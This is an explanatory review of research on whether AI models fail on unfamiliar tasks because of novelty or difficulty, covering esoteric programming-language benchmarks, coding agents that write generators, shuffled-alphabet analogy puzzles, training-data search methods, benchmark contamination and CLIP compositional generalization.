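Tagging is optional, so the counts are too low for every language, but a ratio of more than 300 to 1 leaves plenty of room for error. The counts show that a language is rare, but not that a particular solution is missing from the training data, and a Brainfuck program for adding two numbers could easily be on the web. Sharma and Chopra also argue that companies have little economic reason to train their models specially on languages nobody uses at work.

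The prompts included a full description of the language, and a program had to pass all six tests to count. The models solved only problems among the 20 easiest. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points. The 11.2% came from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model released in March 2026, when it could see how its program had failed and revise it up to five times.

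### Rare, or just awkward?

Brainfuck stores numbers in a row of memory cells. The commands `>` and `<` move along the row, `+` and `-` change the current cell by one, and square brackets repeat whatever is between them until the current cell is zero. The code `[->+<]` adds the current cell to the one on its right. It subtracts one from the current cell, moves right, adds one, moves back, and repeats. If the cells hold 3 and 4, they end up holding 0 and 7.

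Solving the actual problem takes a much longer program. The input "5 7" arrives as three characters, and the program has to turn the digits into numbers, add them, and print "12" as two separate characters. It also has to handle minus signs and sums too large for a cell, which can't hold more than 255. Python does all this automatically. The Brainfuck version therefore requires more work as well as a different notation, and the fall from 100% to 6.2% combines the effects of both.

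Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone doesn't reduce leading models' scores to single digits. AI systems have reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and made new mathematical discoveries. Models also do well in Rust, which is less common than Python. In a separate test, scores fell gradually from about 1.0 to 0.2 as the problems became progressively harder.

These points don't fully answer the objection. The Python scores show that the problems are easy, so the doubt is about the extra work that Brainfuck adds, and Olympiad medals are weak evidence that a model can keep track of hundreds of memory cells. Several of the mathematical systems could also check their work by computer. Rust is a less common language, but it has named variables and ordinary numbers, so it doesn't require Brainfuck's bookkeeping. Requiring six passes out of six can also make a gradual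 decline look like a sudden drop. Sharma and Chopra describe the languages as hard by design, and they concede that a firm causal claim would need an experiment that varies how much models see of an invented language of matched complexity during training.

The paper's scores don't follow the order of rarity either. Befunge-98 has far fewer tagged projects than Brainfuck but a higher best score, so rarity clearly isn't the only thing that affects scores. The differences at the bottom of the table are only one or two problems, so they mean little.

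The errors are hard to interpret for a similar reason. GPT-5.4's Brainfuck programs usually ran but gave wrong results, while its Whitespace programs didn't run at all. Sharma and Chopra link this difference to how rare the languages are, but Whitespace has more tagged projects than Befunge-98, and most of the Befunge-98 programs ran. The rules of the languages offer a simpler explanation. Brainfuck ignores every character that isn't a command, so almost any text with matching brackets will run. The Whitespace interpreter rejected any program that contained a visible character.

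Models score much higher in other rare languages. *EsoLang-Bench* contrasts its results with those of *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, where adding a few checked solutions to the prompt raised scores from 51% to 65% in Minipy and from 17% to 31% in Pyth. Sharma and Chopra attribute this to the languages' similarity to Python. But that similarity makes a language both easier and more familiar, so the comparison can't show whether difficulty or unfamiliarity matters more.

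### The same problems with tools

A few months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the problems to coding agents, which are models connected to software that lets them edit files and run programs. They dropped Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Several other things changed at once:

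| | *EsoLang-Bench* | Follow-up with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | Never, or up to five rounds of revision | As often as the agent likes |
| Use of other languages | None | Any, including Python |
| Files and notes | None; each problem starts afresh | Kept through all 80 problems |
| Tests | Visible to the model during revision | Hidden; the agent learns only how many it passed |
| Graded programs per problem | One | Up to three |

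Two models appear in both studies. For the earlier one, the table gives each model's best result with any style of prompt.

| | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompts only | 6.2% | 11.2% | 0% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.4, agent | 98.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5, prompts only | 0% | 2.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Kimi K2.5, agent | 5.0% | 6.3% | 31.3% | 2.5% |

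GPT-5.4 solved 319 of the 320 problems, or 99.7%, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%. The other four agents ranged from 24.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 86.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The follow-up's settings list Kimi under the name of a different release, so Kimi's two rows may not describe exactly the same model.

GPT-5.4's result shows that the model either knew what it needed about these languages or could work it out by trial and error. Its earlier failures therefore can't mean that it was unable to combine a known algorithm with an obscure language. The clearest case is Whitespace, where every model had scored 0%. *EsoLang-Bench* took this as a sign that models hadn't absorbed the language's syntax, but three of the six models solved every problem when run as agents. Sharma and colleagues note that ordinary editing tools tend to corrupt invisible code without warning, and that a script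 is the practical way to produce it.

#### Programs that write programs

On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly, an approach called metaprogramming that nobody had told them to use. A complete Python solution for adding two integers takes about 40 characters. When Opus 4.6 had to solve the same problem in Brainfuck, it first wrote a 1,884-character program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced a 24,500-character Brainfuck program that passed every test.

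Writing programs this long could produce very low scores by itself. Suppose a model gets each character right 99.9% of the time, and a single error breaks the program. It would complete 40 characters correctly 96% of the time and 1,884 characters 15% of the time, but 24,500 characters practically never. This is only a rough estimate, because real errors aren't independent and not all of them break the program. A generator avoids this problem because the agent has to get only a short Python program right, and the computer writes out the long repetitive stretches.

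To find out how much this mattered, Sharma and colleagues forbade generators in one version of the test and changed the generator's language in others.

| Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No generator allowed | 27 | 29 |
| Generator in Rust | 55 | 79 |
| Generator in JavaScript | 63 | 77 |
| Generator in Python | 64 | 79 |

The agents had the same knowledge of algorithms and Brainfuck with or without the ban, so missing knowledge can't explain a difference of 50 problems for GPT-5.4. The ban took away a reliable way of carrying out a plan. Even so, GPT-5.4 solved 29 problems by hand, compared with at most five in *EsoLang-Bench*. The freedom to run code and keep files probably explains much of that increase, though the extra graded attempts may also have helped.

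The weaker agents had the same tools but benefited much less from them. Sharma and colleagues gave three of them written advice based on what the strongest agents had done, which was to build a generator, reuse its parts, and test before submitting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems both with and without the advice. The researchers then supplied a small library of working Python code for jobs such as assigning memory cells and printing numbers, but no solved problems. Sonnet's score rose from 12 to 64, GPT-5.4 mini's from 5 to 53, and Haiku's from 4 to 7. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently use a good method but not build one, and Haiku could do neither. Allowing more test runs didn't help Haiku either.

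This kind of adaptation is a real ability that ordinary coding tests barely detect. The same six agents all scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test using real Python projects. But this ability isn't quite what the original test set out to measure. An agent that fails may generalise poorly, or it may just be bad at organising a long job. A success doesn't prove that the agent's approach was new either, because the training data could include programs that generate Brainfuck. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they can't inspect that data.

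### Letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet

Psychologists have been arguing about the same ambiguity over results on letter puzzles. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised puzzles like this to study analogy, the ability to see that two situations share a pattern. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of these puzzles.

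Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 depended on the familiar alphabet, so they gave it a shuffled one. The shuffled alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t, and a later stretch runs q a h v g m. For example, if q a h v changes to q a h m, the solver must work out that k w b f changes to k w b t, because m comes two places after v in this alphabet and t comes two places after f. GPT-3 did far worse than people on most puzzles of this sort.

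Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the test more systematic by reordering 2 to 20 letters of the alphabet, or replacing it with a list of symbols. They also recruited 263 people for comparison. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75.4%, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores fell as the alphabet became less familiar. The contrast was weaker on harder puzzles. With one added complication, such as reversing the order of the letters, people scored only 35.8% overall, and they too did much worse with symbols.

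#### Was counting the obstacle?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled puzzles test something besides analogy. To see that m is two places after v, a solver has to locate both letters in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to be bad at counting. GPT-4 scored 21.7% on these puzzles. A version that could write and run code converted the letters to their positions in the list without being asked, and did about as well as people. When told not to run code, that version scored only 22.5%, so its improvement came from running code.

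In Webb, Holyoak and Lu's preprint (2024) of the same paper, GPT-4 solved 70 of 120 puzzles when it could run code, which was not significantly different from the performance of 196 human participants. On one type of puzzle, it got nine out of ten wrong after assuming a step of one place without running code to check. It checked the tenth and got it right. GPT-4 scored nearly the same with a second shuffled alphabet created for the purpose, which is evidence against the published puzzles having been in its training data.

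Lewis and Mitchell, answering the preprint, deny that the puzzles require counting. They argue that a solver needs to understand what "next" and "previous" mean in the shuffled alphabet, not that b is its sixth letter. GPT-4 seemed to understand both terms, since in a comprehension check it named the next letter every time and the previous one at least 97% of the time. They also object that the puzzles were meant to be free of arithmetic, and that code turns them into familiar number patterns.

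Webb and colleagues accept that the code turned a strange problem into a familiar one, but point out that people solve strange problems this way too, and that GPT-4 was given only the strange version and worked out the conversion itself. This is a good defence of GPT-4's ability to solve analogies, but it doesn't show that counting was the only obstacle, because the code did two things. It located the letters, and it replaced the shuffled alphabet with the numbers 0 to 25, a far more familiar sequence. Either could have raised the score. A tool that could only look up letters by position, such as "the letter two places after f", would separate the two effects, because the model would still have to work in the shuffled alphabet.

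GPT-4 could name neighbouring letters, but this doesn't settle whether its failures on letter puzzles show memorisation or added difficulty, because a puzzle can also require working out how far apart two letters are. When Webb and colleagues tested GPT-4 on this with letters that were at most two places apart, it was right only 10.8% of the time.

The results of another of Lewis and Mitchell's experiments are harder to attribute to counting. They used grids of digits with one entry missing, to be filled in from the pattern. In the original version, the gap was always at the bottom right. Moving it elsewhere cut GPT-4's score from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. GPT-4 could identify where the gap was in all nine positions. Replacing the digits with symbols had little effect on scores.

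#### Children and adults

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, gave simple letter puzzles to 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and four models.

| | Latin alphabet | Greek alphabet | List of symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
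| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o scored well above the children in the Latin alphabet but below them in the list of symbols. Practice may have helped the people, since the same rules came up in the same order in each alphabet, but the models also had access to their earlier answers.

Stevenson and colleagues also checked whether the models could find the letters one or two places before or after a given letter. Claude 3.5 did this about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its score on the puzzles fell by 22 points, so an inability to look up letters doesn't explain its decline. However, the models had to answer within ten tokens, which left no room for working, so Claude 3.5 may have found this step harder to combine with others than to do alone.

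Counting is now much less of an obstacle for models that reason before answering. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models' accuracy at counting letters rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with it. If Webb and colleagues are right, models that reason should be able to solve the shuffled puzzles without code.

### Separating novelty from difficulty

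Comparing Python with Brainfuck changes two things together, from familiar to unfamiliar and from easy to laborious. To tell them apart, a researcher needs the other two combinations as well. One is a form that is just as laborious but familiar, and the other is a form that is new but easy. Here are invented scores for one model on the same problems in four languages:

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
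|---|---|---|
| Easy | Python: 100% | New language that works like Python: 85% |
| Laborious | Eight-command language, practised in training: 40% | Equally complex eight-command language, never seen: 10% |

The total gap, from the top left to the bottom right, is 90 points. It divides as follows:

- novelty alone: 100 − 85 = 15 points
- difficulty alone: 100 − 40 = 60 points
- extra loss when both are present: 90 − 15 − 60 = 15 points

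Neither novelty nor difficulty alone accounts for the last 15 points. They could arise because a model that hasn't fully learned the commands makes more mistakes in a long program. Difficulty causes most of this model's drop in score. Another model might also score 100% in Python and 10% in the unseen eight-command language, but 20% in the new easy language and 95% in the practised laborious one. Its gap is also 90 points, but novelty alone accounts for 80 of them and difficulty alone for 5. *EsoLang-Bench* covers only the two conditions in which these models score the same, a familiar easy language and an unfamiliar laborious one, so it can't distinguish between them.

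Forms that are laborious but common in training data are the hardest to find, because people seldom make heavy use of laborious forms. The invented language that Sharma and Chopra suggest would provide one. A researcher could make up two equally complex languages, train one copy of a model on each, and test both copies on both languages. Ciphers sometimes allow this comparison without an invented language, as when McCoy and colleagues compared a common shift of three places with a rare shift of two.

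New but easy forms are simpler to make. One could start by renaming Python's keywords. Khouja and colleagues did something similar when they respelled languages in their linguistics puzzles. The risk is that the new form is so close to the old one that a model barely has to adapt.

When a researcher can't test all four conditions, people's scores can give a rough measure of difficulty. This works best when both forms of the task are equally unfamiliar to the participants, as in Khouja and colleagues' trial. In the letter puzzles, people also know the ordinary alphabet, so a fall in their scores on other alphabets could come from unfamiliarity or added difficulty. Their scores held steady across alphabets on the simplest puzzles but fell when harder puzzles used symbols. *EsoLang-Bench* has no such baseline. One of its creators solved most of the problems using the same language descriptions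 as the models, but with an interpreter to test each attempt. Sharma and Chopra make no claim about how other programmers would do.

Human scores are most informative when they rise on the questions where models' scores fall. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), models scored close to the maximum on genuine riddles and significantly lower on altered ones, while people found the altered ones much easier. Added difficulty is a poor explanation for a drop on questions that people find easier. But *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem caused people and models to fail in similar ways, so a drop after a small change isn't unique to models. A human baseline also can't reveal difficulties that people don't have. For example, adults can run a finger along a list of symbols, which may be why they did so well where GPT-4 needed code.

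Tools help with that last problem if they take over the labour without translating the task into a familiar form. A Python generator doesn't meet this condition, because it lets the model work in Python. An interpreter that only shows what a Brainfuck program did is a better control, and the ban on generators came close to this. Under the ban, GPT-5.4 still failed on 51 of the 80 problems. Some of those failures may be due to novelty, but writing thousands of characters by hand without a mistake is hard even for someone who knows the language well.

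## Searching the training data for the combination

Whether a model fails from unfamiliarity or from difficulty matters only if the combination really is unfamiliar. Researchers who didn't write the training set themselves have mostly had to rely on indirect evidence of this, such as Skill-Mix's calculation or the GitHub counts for obscure programming languages. But the developers of a few models have published their training data, which anyone with enough computing power can search for the combination.

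A search can confirm that the training data contains the combination, but it can only rule out forms of the combination that it is able to recognise.

### Looking for the same words in the same order

In *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2023) used exact search to measure how much of a model's writing is new. They gave each model 1,000 passages to continue and split the continuations into sequences of two words, three words and so on. They checked whether each sequence occurred in the training set or earlier in the same text. Three of the models were trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, and OpenAI's GPT-2 on 7.7 billion words of web pages.

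The researchers ran the same check on the human text that originally followed each passage, because original writing also contains common sequences such as "of the". In the Wikipedia data, 6% of the two-word sequences in the human text were new, compared with 2% to 3% in the models' text. For three-word sequences, the figures were 31% and 17% to 22%. For sequences longer than six words, almost all of the models' sequences were new, a higher share than in the human text. Yet GPT-2 sometimes reproduced training passages more than 1,000 words long. Models mostly don't copy, but nobody can assume that a particular answer is original without checking it.

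Researchers can now run such searches on much larger collections. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a tool that builds a compressed index of a corpus, which researchers can use to count a string, find where it occurs and recover the surrounding text. The tool builds this index 18 times as fast as the best earlier implementation of the same method, with less than a third of the memory. It also indexes raw characters instead of the word fragments that language models process, which makes searches more flexible.

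Exact search works well for a combination with only one written form, such as "siraP". It is much less useful for a sorting algorithm in Befunge-98, because programmers could write that program in many ways and no single phrase occurs in all of them. Exact search also counts a reworded training sentence as original, because it compares wording rather than meaning.

### Counting phrases that share a document

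The parts of a combination can appear in the same document without standing next to each other. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* looks for such cases in the Pile, the public corpus from which the Pythia family of language models learned. The method has three steps:

1. Take test questions with their correct answers, or sentences with their translations, and cut both sides into short phrases.
2. Use a separate model to pick out pairs, one phrase from each side, that are close in meaning.
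3. Count the documents that contain both phrases of a pair.

Dividing by the number of times the question phrase occurs gives an estimate of how strongly the corpus links the two:

strength of link = documents with both phrases ÷ occurrences of the question phrase

If a question phrase occurs 2,000 times and 50 documents contain both phrases, the strength of the link is 0.025. The researchers then checked whether the model gave higher probabilities to pairs with stronger links.

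For trivia questions, the rank correlation was above 0.35 (1 would mean identical rankings). Translation showed no significant correlation, and larger models produced more phrase pairs that no document in the Pile contains. Translation scores rose with the number of relevant pairs in the corpus, but the paper notes that this is ambiguous, because more relevant text gives a model more to memorise and also more to generalise from.

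One of the two search tools available to the researchers, infini-gram, estimates how often two phrases appear in the same document, but it sometimes missed pairs with low counts. They used it only for single phrases and counted pairs with a slower, exact tool. Anyone who wants to show that a combination is rare faces the same problem, because a method that is accurate enough for common pairs can give a count of zero for a pair that appears in three documents.

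Pair counts can also be too high, because a page can mention two names for unrelated reasons. For example, a page of film news might mention Brad Pitt at the top and the dubbing actor Tobias Meister at the bottom.

### How common the wording is

Even when a combination is absent from the training data, the words around it may be common or rare there. Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, measured this for two Pythia models and two OLMo models, whose corpus, Dolma, is also public. They looked up how often each seven-token sequence in a test item occurs in the corpus and scored it from 1 (the rarest tenth) to 10 (the most common tenth). An item's popularity is the average of these scores. On tasks that need world knowledge, the models generally did better on more popular items, by up to 20% on a test of physical common sense. Popularity made little difference on grammar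 tasks.

They then replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms, which are usually rarer. On three of the four knowledge tasks, accuracy fell by between 16% and 28% of its original value. The larger OLMo model, for example, went from 85% to 65% on questions about cause and effect. On the grammar tasks, accuracy fell by between 7% and 16%.

Some of that loss may come from poor substitutes, since a dictionary synonym can be subtly wrong in its new sentence. The main check on meaning was another language model, which judged that 95% of a sample still meant the same. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about rewording test items to make them new. Rewording also makes the language rarer, so a model may fail because of the wording even when it could have handled the combination.

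Ruzzetti and colleagues also tested whether verbatim memory could explain which questions the models got right. They gave each model the first half of a test item to see whether it would reproduce the second half. The results predicted correct answers no better than always guessing the more frequent outcome. But a model can depend on familiar wording without being able to recite any of the items.

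### The same content in other words

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a corpus contains the fact that Tobias Meister dubs Brad Pitt. Here is how three kinds of search would handle five possible training texts:

| Training text | Exact phrase | Both names in one document | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tobias Meister dubs Brad Pitt" | Found | Found | Found |
| "In German, Brad Pitt has the voice of Tobias Meister" | Missed | Found | Found |
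| The same fact in Korean, with the names in Korean letters | Missed | Missed | Found only if the search model handles both languages |
| A quiz written by an AI model: "Which Berlin actor is Pitt's German voice? Meister." | Missed | Missed | Probably found |
| Film news that mentions both men separately | Missed | Found wrongly | Probably ignored |

Removing exact copies of test questions from a corpus leaves much related material behind. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions, synthetic data and "distilled" samples, which are training examples taken from another model's output. Distilled samples are especially problematic because they can pass on a combination the other model learned from a corpus that nobody is searching.

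#### Scoring similarity

Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues (2023), in *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?*, compared meanings instead of words. They used a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists is at most 1. For a test item and a training item, they calculated

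score = 100 × (similarity of the questions + similarity of the answers) ÷ 2.

The questions "What is a tool for indicating air pressure?" and "Which weather instrument measures air pressure?" scored 95 as a pair. Both have the answer "barometer", but they share hardly any wording apart from "air pressure", so a search for long matching phrases would miss the overlap. Another pair, which scored 88, asks for the results of two different football matches that both ended 3–0. A model that had learned to answer "3–0" to questions of this kind could get the second question right.

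To set a limit, the researchers read the most similar pairs at different scores. They chose 60 because they found no item below that score that a model could have answered from memory. They also dropped any item whose answer shared a word with the answer of its closest training item. For one reading test, only 652 of 3,277 items remained.

They searched only the question-and-answer sets used in the later stage of training, so a surviving item could still have been in the pretraining corpus. They controlled for this by comparing two versions of a model, one of which had extra training in simple numerical reasoning. Anything in the pretraining corpus would help both versions equally. On the surviving items, the extra training raised scores from 41.7 to 45.5 in the reading test and from 41.9 to 52.6 in another test that requires several steps of reasoning. Memory of similar questions is unlikely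 to explain those gains.

#### Reworded test items in a published corpus

The largest search of this kind so far found far more overlap than standard checks do. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a newer model in the OLMo family. They took 1% of the pretraining data and all the data from the later stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each test item, they found the training texts closest in meaning and used a language model to judge whether up to 100 of them from each dataset were duplicates. They counted a text as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. For example, one test item was to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the corpus contained a different program that does the same thing.

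By this standard, the data included duplicates of every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of a set of competition problems from the website CodeForces. The researchers then applied the filters that several AI developers use to remove test items. No single filter caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Together, the filters caught 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

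The 76% depends heavily on the judge, because one flagged text is enough to mark a problem as duplicated. If each problem had 100 candidates and the judge wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would mark 63% of the problems without duplicates as duplicated. A stronger model rechecked the flagged texts, but the researchers labelled only 190 pairs by hand, too few to rule out an error rate that low. The true figure could also be higher, because the judge missed 30% of one kind of CodeForces duplicate and the researchers didn't search most of the pretraining data. The MBPP result is more reliable, since about 40% of the closest matches to its items were duplicates.

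Spiesberger and colleagues then trained models on reworded versions of test items. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, training on reworded versions of half the items raised Olmo 3's accuracy from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Accuracy rose on both halves, including the half with no duplicates in training. Training on texts that were only close in meaning had almost no effect. None of the MuSR training improved the score on a similar test, though the model was near chance on that test, so an improvement would have been hard to detect. When the training data included reworded versions at a more realistic rate, four of each item per 10,000 examples, accuracy on the half without duplicates was 10 to 11 points higher than without them in three different models. The effect varied between tests, and reworded logic puzzles hardly helped.

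This is a problem for anyone who searches only for the combination in the test. Suppose a corpus contains no Befunge-98 program for the task but does contain reworded versions of the other tasks in the same set. The search would correctly find no match, but the model could still have trained on material that helps with this test and little else.

### Replacing the words instead of searching for them

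When a test depends on particular words, researchers can swap them for words they know are new. This became necessary for COGS when people began using it on pretrained models, because Kim and Linzen's limits on words like "hedgehog" apply only to the last stage of those models' training.

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) measured how much this matters. They used T5, a language model that Google had pretrained on C4, the same collection of web text in which researchers counted shift ciphers. T5 scored about 83% on the held-out combinations with the original words. The researchers then tried two kinds of replacement for "hedgehog" and the other restricted words. First, they used invented strings such as "bahufowu", after searching C4 to confirm that it didn't contain them. Second, they added new tokens to the model's vocabulary, which guarantees that the model has never seen them. Each new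 token needs a starting set of numbers to represent it inside the model, and the researchers tried several.

They also added a control set of new sentences that use each word in the same role as in training. The middle column below leaves out the cases that require new sentence structures, to make it comparable with the control.

| Restricted words | All held-out combinations | Known words in new roles | Control: same roles as in training |
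|---|---|---|---|
| Original English words | 83% | 96% | 97% |
| Invented strings | 64–69% | 74–80% | 70–78% |
| New tokens, random starting numbers | 32% | 37% | 79% |
| New tokens, other starting numbers | 6% | 7% | 38–40% |

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky conclude that earlier work had overestimated how well pretrained models generalise, by 14 to 19 points with invented strings and by about 51 with new tokens. The control suggests that the two gaps have different causes. With invented strings, the model did at least as well in new roles as in old ones, so its lower score seems to come from general trouble with strange words rather than from moving them from subject to object. With new tokens and random starting numbers, the model did fail on the combination itself, as accuracy fell from 79% in the old roles to 37% in the new ones.

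A model with a general rule for turning subjects into objects should apply it to any noun it has learned. T5 had learned the training sentences with the new tokens perfectly, and it could produce those tokens, since about 97% of its answers in the known-word cases contained at least one. Pretraining made a smaller T5 worse with new tokens, lowering its score from 75% with no pretraining to 28% with the full amount. New tokens are an artificial handicap, though. People see new words in familiar letters, as Berko's children heard "wug" in familiar sounds, so invented strings are a closer equivalent.

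*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extended the experiment and confirmed the pattern. Pretrained models scored much lower when the words were replaced, but models without pretraining did not. This is good evidence that earlier exposure was responsible, since inherently harder words should have lowered the scores of both.

### Objects that never appear together in the training images

Before researchers can count how often a combination appears in a set of images, they have to identify what each picture shows. Two studies from 2025 tried this with CLIP, a type of model that matches images to text, and they seem to contradict each other. CLIP turns a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers, and training makes the lists more similar when the caption belongs to the picture.

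Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, started from two standard collections of captioned photographs. They listed 945 nouns from the captions and searched for them in the training data of each CLIP model. The training data came from public collections of between 3 million and 400 million captioned pictures. They kept the test items with a co-occurrence count of zero, meaning that no training picture contained all of the item's objects, provided that each object appeared somewhere in the training data.

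In one task, the models ranked photographs for a given caption, and an answer was correct if the right photograph was in the top ten. The models did about as well on captions with unseen combinations as on captions with combinations they had seen. In the reverse task, finding the caption for a photograph, they did slightly worse on unseen combinations than on seen ones, but their scores were still high.

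The frequency of the individual objects did predict success. Wiedemer and colleagues combined the frequencies using a geometric mean, which for two objects is the square root of the product of their frequencies. An object with 1,000,000 training pictures and one with 100 have a geometric mean of 10,000, the same as two objects with 10,000 pictures each. Their ordinary average would be 500,050, so a single rare object lowers the geometric mean much more. The models succeeded more often when the geometric mean was higher, on both seen and unseen combinations. The researchers conclude that CLIP learns to recognise objects separately and can recombine them.

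#### When a count of zero is wrong

The search counted an object only if the caption named it and an automatic image tagger also found it in the picture. This avoids many false matches, but it can give a count of zero for a combination that is in the data. For example, a photo of a dog on a sofa captioned "Rex at home" counts for neither the dog nor the sofa.

The search misses a larger share of matching pictures when the combination has more objects. Suppose it detects each visible object half the time, independently of the others. It would count one in four pictures that show a given pair of objects, but only one in 32 that show a given set of five. If the training data contained ten pictures with all five objects, there would still be a 73% chance that the search found none of them.

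In the task that starts from a caption, between 17% and 44% of the test items counted as unseen combinations, compared with between 89% and 98% in the task that starts from a photograph. Wiedemer and colleagues attribute the difference to background objects, which captions mention inconsistently. Many of the combinations counted as unseen in the photograph task may therefore have been in the training data.

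A search can also correctly find no examples of a combination even though the training data contains parts of it. The data might have no pictures of a dog, a sofa and a lamp together but thousands of each pair. Wiedemer and colleagues mention this limitation and leave pairs for later work.

### Pairs that appear together less often than chance

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, looked at pairs and used a graded measure. The number of captions that contain both words isn't a good guide by itself, because two common words will often meet by accident. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this:

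PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) ÷ (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here p(a) and p(b) are the shares of captions that contain each word, and p(a, b) is the share that contains both. If the words are independent, the fraction is 1 and the PMI is 0. The PMI is positive if the words appear together more often than they would by chance, and negative if they do so less often.

In a hypothetical set of a million captions, 2,000 contain "rifle", 5,000 contain "soldier" and 5,000 contain "muffin". By chance, we would expect 10 captions to contain both "rifle" and "soldier", and 10 to contain both "rifle" and "muffin".

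| Pair | Expected together | Actually together | PMI (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle and soldier | 10 | 500 | log 50 = 3.9 |
| Rifle and muffin | 10 | 1 | log 0.1 = −2.3 |

"Soldier" and "muffin" are equally common, so the difference in PMI comes entirely from how often each appears with the word it is paired with. A pair that never occurs would have a PMI of minus infinity, so Qu and Xie add a small constant to the counts. They also scale the probabilities differently from this example, which shifts all values by about the same amount and hardly affects the ranking.

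They calculated PMI from the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images, and tested CLIP models trained on it. They chose 200,000 pairs, each with a main object and an accessory. For each pair, a language model wrote a caption, such as one describing a blueberry muffin perched on a marksman's rifle, and an image generator drew the scene. CLIP then had to pick the main object's label from a standard list.

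Accuracy rose with the PMI of the pair, with a correlation of 0.97. The correlation must describe averages over groups of images, since a single answer is either right or wrong, so it measures how consistent the trend is, not how large. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of images with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. A much larger CLIP model narrowed the gap only slightly, from 14.8 points to 13.4.

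The image generator may be bad at drawing unusual pairs, so CLIP's errors could be due to poor pictures. To reduce this problem, Qu and Xie pasted small pictures of accessories onto real photographs. The correlation was weaker, at 0.75, but the gap between the extremes was still 10 points. Training CLIP further on pasted photographs cut the gap to 1 point on other pasted photographs but made little difference on the generated images. The model therefore seems to have learned to handle pasting more than unusual pairs.

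### How both results can hold

The two experiments test CLIP on different tasks. In one, CLIP looks for a photograph of a dog, a frisbee and a bench, and every object in the caption helps it find the match. A program that scored each object separately and added up the results could do well, and Wiedemer and colleagues describe retrieval in similar terms. In the other, CLIP has to name the rifle in a picture that also contains a distracting muffin. A model that recognises rifles partly by the soldiers around them would be less accurate on this second task but could still find the right photograph from a full caption.

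Wiedemer and colleagues used real, captioned photographs of scenes that somebody came across, whereas many of Qu and Xie's low-PMI pictures show scenes that hardly anyone would photograph.

A count of zero and a low PMI also identify different combinations. If two words each appear in 100 of a million captions, chance predicts 0.01 captions with both, so a count of zero is expected and the objects may still go together well. The rifle and the muffin have a count above zero, so they would be a "seen" combination, although the words clearly appear together less often than chance predicts. Comparing seen with unseen combinations can therefore miss a difference between low-PMI and high-PMI combinations.

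Most likely, CLIP recognises objects well enough to find them in new combinations, but an unusual combination makes each object somewhat harder to recognise. Scoring the same pictures on both tasks and sorting them by both measures would test this.

Neither experiment tests whether CLIP can match each property to the right object, as in a red cube beside a blue ball. CLIP does worse at this. Peng, Uselis and colleagues, in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, tested nine CLIP models on artificial images and found that accuracy fell steadily as more pairings of property and object were missing from training. They also examined a popular test in which the model must choose between a correct caption and one with the properties swapped. A model could often choose correctly by picking the more familiar caption, because about 80% of the correct captions contained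 pairings that occur in COCO, a public set of captioned photographs, compared with 42% of the swapped ones.

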